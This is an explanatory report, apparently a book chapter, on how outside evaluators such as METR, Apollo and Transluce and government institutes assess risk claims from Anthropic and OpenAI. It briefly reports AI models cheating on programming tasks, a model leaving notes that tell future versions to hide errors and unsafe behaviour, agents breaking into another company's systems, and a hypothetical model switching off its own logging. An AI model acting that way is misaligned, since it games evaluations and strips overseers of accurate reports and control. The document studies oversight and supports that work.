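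METR then comments on the redactions, which requires access to both versions. It considers what kind of information Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are true, whether the company fairly weighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any redacted passage bears on METR's own disagreements. In the pilot, METR found the redactions small and justified. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of what it had removed about differences between models, and the final report included more on the subject.

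Finally, Anthropic reads the review before publication, because METR has signed a nondisclosure agreement. The company made no changes to the pilot review.

METR's work combines what ISO/IEC 17029 calls validation and verification. An examiner can only validate the claim that "the risk is very low", because it is a forecast. Many of the supporting claims are about the past, such as how Anthropic trained the model or how its staff answered a survey, and METR can verify those if it gets the records.

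### Agreement, with growing reservations

METR agreed with the pilot report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR's main objection was that this might not apply to simple thoughts. A model could recognise that it is being tested, or favour its own goals, almost by instinct and without writing anything down. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, though it still thought such behaviour unlikely in a model with such limited ability. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had since improved its report.

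In March 2026, METR next reviewed Anthropic's report on the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but raised more doubts about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Many of Anthropic's behaviour tests used artificial scenarios, which a model might recognise as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. For instance, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks. The misbehaviour was mild and did not amount to a dangerous hidden goal, but an assessment that missed it might also have missed something worse. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

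Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR put more than two dozen points to Anthropic during this review, and changed its mind in response to some of the answers. For example, Anthropic privately disclosed flaws in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that the report's other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

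The public version of the risk report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk, although METR would have released part of one passage. Anthropic gave "public safety" as the reason for one redaction, but METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate.

METR wrote separate reviews of the draft it received on 11 February and the revised draft of 3 March. The revisions let it drop two significant and six minor objections. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers consult the one about the original draft. Publishing both is a simple solution to a problem with AVERI's scheme, in which a company can fix faults before the public sees the auditor's conclusions. By comparing the two reviews, readers can see which faults the company fixed only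 after an outsider had pointed them out.

Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for weeks without a major incident by the time METR finished, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record. This is good evidence, but an examiner who has to give an opinion before release will not have it.

### A conclusion without enough support

The May 2026 review was the most critical. It covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the risk that a model could automate research and development. If AI systems automated AI research in particular, progress might become too fast for people to control. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said, "We do not think the report adequately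 supports its conclusion."

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule anything out, so the company fell back on the survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

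This was not quite what happened. At first, three people said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, as Anthropic told METR in correspondence, and the company had counted the missing answer as a no.

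Correcting the count would not have fixed the survey, because even 16 answers of "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", the lowest option, could not show that the risk was very low. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had told employees in the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule a danger in or out, and had asked in one table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of those conversations. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

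Two of METR's objections were to the argument rather than the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, for example, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see a case for it. It also thought that ruling out full automation was not enough. Progress could become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, even with people still choosing the direction of research.

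METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Had METR relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Separate grades for reasoning and agreement are useful because a reader can be reassured about Opus 4.6 and still be less sure that Anthropic can be trusted to show that a model is safe.

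METR again produced two reviews and shared both with Anthropic on 27 April. In the original, METR faulted the company for miscounting the missing answer. In the updated review, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the wording, which it expected the company to do, and dropped that objection and a minor one. This left no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR kept its verdict and its objections to the reasoning, because the survey was weak however Anthropic described it.

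The process took two months, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the February report's claims nor METR's review covered.

While the two sides were still trying out the process, Anthropic also kept a general right to stop METR from publishing either of the 2026 reviews. It let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had not appeared. The nondisclosure agreement was mainly meant to protect secrets, and its only effect was that METR reworded one minor objection in March that revealed too much about Opus 4.6's training. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

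### A report that METR wrote itself

In these reviews METR responded to claims that Anthropic had chosen to make. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR instead built its own case about the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot exercise. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March and read the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public evidence about how they kept such agents under control.

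METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. METR stated that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where explicitly noted in the report.

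This was an assessment, but mostly not verification, because the company had made no argument for METR to confirm. An examiner who chooses the question can look at a danger that the developer left out of its own report, but they have a harder time saying that the company has failed, because they aren't holding it to a particular statement.

### Six desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we ...". He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI promised something similar.

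That month Anthropic and five other companies also signed the White House accord, the voluntary pledge on outside auditors and evaluators. Its wording is loose enough to cover METR. The companies' later promise to hire an external auditor by the end of December fits METR less well, because METR does not accept payment and has not audited Anthropic against any standard.

Negotiations over outside access were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Some information, such as how a company has trained a model, can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication,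 and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

Under the agreement, six METR employees became embedded assessors, outside examiners who work inside the developer. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reported that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the assessors as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The assessors still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the details of model architecture.

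Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This is a large change from the terms of the spring reviews, which let Anthropic suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described as follows.

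| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluator may publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. This fills a gap, because METR left those chapters out of its May review, saying it lacked the expertise. But SecureBio works on the weakest terms of the outside reviewers. It still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, even though the chapter covers one of the gravest risks in the report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom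 after this review.

Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, may do a broader range of work. Anthropic said in September that it was arranging for Faculty to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Reuters did not report a tier for Faculty, but Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were all at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

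AVERI's Brundage wanted a standard to settle whether auditors should work on company laptops, among other practical questions. Such laptops help to protect confidential information, and Anthropic had some reason for caution because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed that they had reached nothing sensitive. But a company can usually monitor its own laptops, which makes it harder for auditors to hide their tests from the developer, as AVERI's paper advised them to do.

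### What METR has published since

METR published three pieces about Anthropic within three weeks of the announcement, all under arrangements separate from the embedded team. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their engagement began before Anthropic announced the new agreement, and the company still had a veto over this review, though it required no redactions.

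The other two appeared on 5 November and drew on much deeper access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

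This was an evaluation, while the companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came closer to verification. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

METR read both the private and public versions of the August report, which gave slightly different impressions. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators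 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but only someone with access to the private version could have seen how close it came to being false and how unsure Anthropic was.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, went further and said that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR cannot make Anthropic act on such a reading. The company promised its own report on where it stood against the policy.

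Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had made many redactions and that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

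That is a serious reason, and hidden evidence is not unusual. Shareholders don't see a company's ledgers either, but they can rely on a licensed auditor who has followed a published standard, while METR's readers can rely only on its reputation.

McCandlish also said that this work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The assessment therefore does not test the new terms, which allow Anthropic much narrower redactions. METR's inquiry into hacking incidents involving AI agents is separate from both, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

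### Six people and a bank

Anthropic compared the embedded team to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Employee-level access also means having as much to read as an employee does, and a team of six that is also designing its own tests would spend most of its time keeping up.

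The November assessment, which took about 27 person-weeks to answer essentially one question, gives a rough idea of what six people can do. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten investigations of that size if they did nothing else. A small team can also find serious faults quickly when it knows where to look. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

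Krell would not dispute this. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but it is a mistake to treat the rest as checked. So the embedded team could support a statement such as "we examined this monitoring system and it missed these attacks", but not the statement that Anthropic has no other serious problems. In AVERI's scheme, supporting that would take an audit well above the lowest level.

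Working inside the company should help the team handle the volume of material, because employees can tell them where to look. How much it helps depends on how willing employees are to give an outsider bad news about their employer. Being inside also increases the threat of over-familiarity, which ISO/IEC 17029 warns about. Bank examiners rotate partly for this reason.

METR's dependence on Anthropic's consent is probably a bigger difference from banking than the number of people. A bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot send away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic chose it and agreed to the arrangement. Experts told Reuters that this kind of dependence made them concerned about evaluators' independence. If Anthropic ignored a finding or ended the arrangement, METR's main recourse would be to tell the public.

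Bank examiners also have detailed rules to check banks against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) warned in September that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She argued that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The May review supports her argument. METR had a specific claim to assess, a document and months of correspondence, but much of the dispute was still about what would count as evidence.

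The comparison does hold for access. Before October, METR mostly saw what Anthropic sent in response to its questions, and a reviewer can't ask about a problem it has no reason to suspect. Someone who works inside the company and can log in to its systems may come across it. Krell himself would rather have the arrangement than not, but he calls it a pilot and says the test is whether Anthropic adds more embedded examiners as its models become more capable.

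## Research groups as assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

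All four are mainly research groups. Apollo studies "scheming", in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Transluce builds tools for understanding how models behave. Such groups know better than most auditors how a model might fool the people testing it, but they have less practice in checking another organisation's claims against its records.

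OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, on narrower terms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers usually received early versions of a model before release, and the company reviewed and approved whatever they published. Its contracts treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is still using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

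### Six days on site after a break-in

Apollo's main example was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo argued that the problem arose much earlier in development than outside testers normally look. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

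Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the breach. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The three investigators spent at most 18 person-days on site, while METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 135 person-days.

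The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, although they considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is doing and why. More days on site would have let the investigators do more of the analysis themselves, but would not have given them better ways to understand groups of agents.

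That summer, METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Four assignments

Apollo has the assignment closest to verification. It is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for "subversion", attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned with the developers' intentions and under their control. OpenAI has already reported behaviour of this sort in GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers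 to assess AI safety*.

Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces from OpenAI's announcement. In paraphrase, they are:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while people inside OpenAI were using them.
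4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. The format resembles one Apollo proposed six weeks earlier in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommended building assessments around safety claims that an outsider can verify or falsify.

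As an evaluator, METR will mainly search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards for its responses. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts from training and testing, and OpenAI's monitoring records. It chooses what to look for and which experiments to do within that one run.

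This freedom suits a research group, but if METR finds nothing, readers will not know how reassured to be unless METR and OpenAI have agreed beforehand how thorough a search would be enough. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones pointed out. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second test of the monitoring system.

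For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning, selected unpublished tests and a large number of transcripts. They will also read safety case documentation, in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe enough. Transluce will publish a report, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment to follow in early 2027.

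OpenAI has asked outsiders to review its methods before. When it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to critique it instead. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and explained why it rejected the other suggestions. Transluce's review could be useful to Apollo in a similar way, because Apollo's second claim is reassuring only if the tests are good at provoking subversion.

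Goodfire will study the insides of models during training to help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI said in its announcement that its own researchers are the main audience. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. If Goodfire finds a fault, its job is to help OpenAI repair it, and any later verdict by Goodfire on that repair would count as self-review under ISO/IEC 17029. Goodfire could still learn things that no outside tester would, such as whether a model that appears honest represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

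### Confirming that something never happened

Apollo's claims are short, but none would be easy to confirm. The third is about the past, so Apollo can at least try to verify it. A single clear case of attempted subversion would disprove it, but to confirm it, Apollo would have to show that there were no such cases anywhere.

Reading a sample is not enough. Suppose that staff at OpenAI had used models in two million separate sessions, and Apollo read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding any subversion. The same calculation as for the filter in the earlier example, this time with no failures, gives the 95% upper bound on the true rate p:

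(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001.

That is one session in a thousand, so there could have been as many as 2,000 attempts even if the sample contained none. To lower that limit, Apollo would need to monitor all the sessions automatically and know how often the monitoring misses an attempt. Apollo's third conclusion therefore depends heavily on its fourth, about whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

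The fourth claim is partly a prediction. Apollo can run experiments in which a model has a reason to hide something and check whether OpenAI's monitors detect it. But "would be detectable" also covers reasoning that no model has produced yet, and in ISO/IEC's terms Apollo can only validate that part. The second claim has a similar weakness, since someone may later invent a stronger test.

The first claim may be the most practical place to start, because rewards leave records that Apollo can check to see whether training ever gave a model a higher score for concealing what it was doing. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could come to favour what they predicted the grader would reward over what the user had asked for. Apollo therefore has some idea of what a bad incentive looks like, but it still needs the records for every stage of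 training that might have created one. That requirement became the subject of a public argument in December.

### The rules

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and particular periods, according to UA.News. A limited scope is normal in verification, but conclusions must be equally limited. If Apollo sees three models over two months, it can report on those models in that period, but it can't conclude that models in general have not attempted subversion. Assessors may ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

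Even within the agreed scope, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find this promise hard to check, since a record of how OpenAI rewarded its best model could be both embarrassing and a trade secret. AVERI's paper recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. OpenAI's contract with Apollo allows three good reasons, so Apollo can infer less from a refusal.

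Transluce's assessors work on OpenAI's premises, using devices OpenAI lends them. OpenAI also pays for the computing, and Transluce may bring some of its own tools and tests. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has reason to protect its secrets, but this approval also gives it a say in who examines it.

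Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. It must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so an employee could not raise a concern quietly. METR had more freedom in its 2025 review of Anthropic, when it could contact staff privately.

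OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms are better than those of the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, when METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and had no right to disclose redactions independently.

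Transluce also controls the text of its report, except that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose OpenAI's tests work well on the models in public use but miss deception in a newer internal one. Transluce could report the first finding in full, but it could say publicly about the second at most that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise before release, which would make the unpublished result the more important one.

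OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles for outside assessors that the company published in September. Delaying disclosure of a security hole is good practice, since publishing it at once would help attackers. A finding that training rewarded deception is different, because outsiders can't exploit it in the same way and the public may want to know before the company has dealt with it.

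If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so at least one group outside management will know what OpenAI removed. As Transluce describes the process, appeals end within OpenAI's own governance, and no regulator or outside arbitrator hears them.

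OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which AVERI's paper recommends too. These waiting periods discourage assessors from going easy on a company that might soon employ them. They can also protect the company, because AI developers fear that people who have worked in one laboratory will take its secrets to another.

Some conflicts of interest would remain even if everyone followed these rules. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A waiting period for individual employees would not by itself stop a developer from buying the whole firm. Transluce accepts no fee for its pilot, but any group that studies frontier models needs access to them, and an assessor that offends a developer may find it harder to get access again.

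### If OpenAI declines to attest

The strictest publication rule bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, an authorised engineer might tell Apollo that an internal model tried to switch off the logging of its own actions, and that the team recorded the incident as a software fault. If this were true, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use would probably be false. Apollo would ask OpenAI for an attestation and, if OpenAI gave one, could report the incident, subject to any redactions.

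If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to find its own evidence, such as the session transcript or an alert from the monitoring system. With the transcript, it can report the attempt as its own finding without relying on the engineer's word. But the session may have involved a model outside the agreed scope, OpenAI may withhold the transcript on security grounds, or the model may even have switched off the log.

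Without such evidence, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said. It can say, for example, that it could not reach a view on the claim because OpenAI declined to attest to relevant information from its staff. Readers would then know that something was unresolved, but not whether it was an attempt to disable logging or a disagreement about a date.

OpenAI could have a fair reason to decline. The engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and few companies would formally confirm a statement they had not checked. The rule keeps gossip out of a public report, but it also gives the company that made the claim a good deal of control over the evidence against it.

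Apollo's right to disclose refusals puts some pressure on OpenAI to attest to true statements, because an unexplained refusal looks bad. The pressure works only if refusals are rare, because readers will learn to ignore them if OpenAI's lawyers routinely decline almost every request.

In METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, employees provided a check on the company's attestations. Under Apollo's terms, the company's formal statement also serves as a check on what employees say.

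### "Employee-like access"

The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted less access and called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

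Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

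Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Tomek Korbak, a former employee, was the technical contact for the outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach. According to the Russian news site Pravda.ru (*Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*), he wrote that the programme treats assessors like contractors hired for particular tasks.

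OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

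OpenAI is right that there are no common standards, which explains why four assessors have four different sets of terms. But it does not explain why those terms are narrower than what Altman had offered, since there were no standards when he made the offer either. Anthropic had by then given METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI presents the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly meets them. But he reads the company's failure to mention Altman's stronger pledge as a retreat. He still welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible assessors and let them in voluntarily.

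The disagreement became public in early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had publicly tried to influence the decision while talks continued.

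The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Apollo's work has two stages. Chen was talking about initial access, and Meinke about the whole assessment. If OpenAI means to give access to more models and periods later, much of the disagreement is about timing. Infobae reports that neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

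If the scope stays as Meinke described it, Apollo can't do what OpenAI announced. Records from one stage of one model's training give little evidence of what other models did when OpenAI's staff were using them, though the largest run is a sensible place to look for bad incentives. Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

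When accountants decline to give a conclusion, investors treat it as a serious warning. Apollo's readers have no such convention, so how they interpret a missing conclusion will depend largely on how plainly Apollo explains what it asked for and did not get. Its agreement allows it to explain this. Nobody has announced a date for the final report.

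## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms that those companies agreed to. Britain and the United States also have government testers, but neither team has a legal right to see a model.

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one, part of the federal standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's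 new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The American institute did nearly all its published testing under the name CAISI.

### What the institutes do

AISI measures how much AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, tries to break their safeguards, and checks them for misbehaviour. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI has worked on this basis with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and signed a similar agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. It also does some of the work of a research lab, publishing free testing software and awarding grants for alignment research.

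CAISI's mandate is wider and more political. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and helps write voluntary standards.

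In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In AVERI's scheme, the lowest level of audit includes the power to switch off safety filters.

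The institutes pass their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work, including tests of safeguards against biological misuse, with "concrete improvements in our systems", but does not specify what they were. According to OpenAI's account in CyberScoop, an earlier project with the American institute found two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

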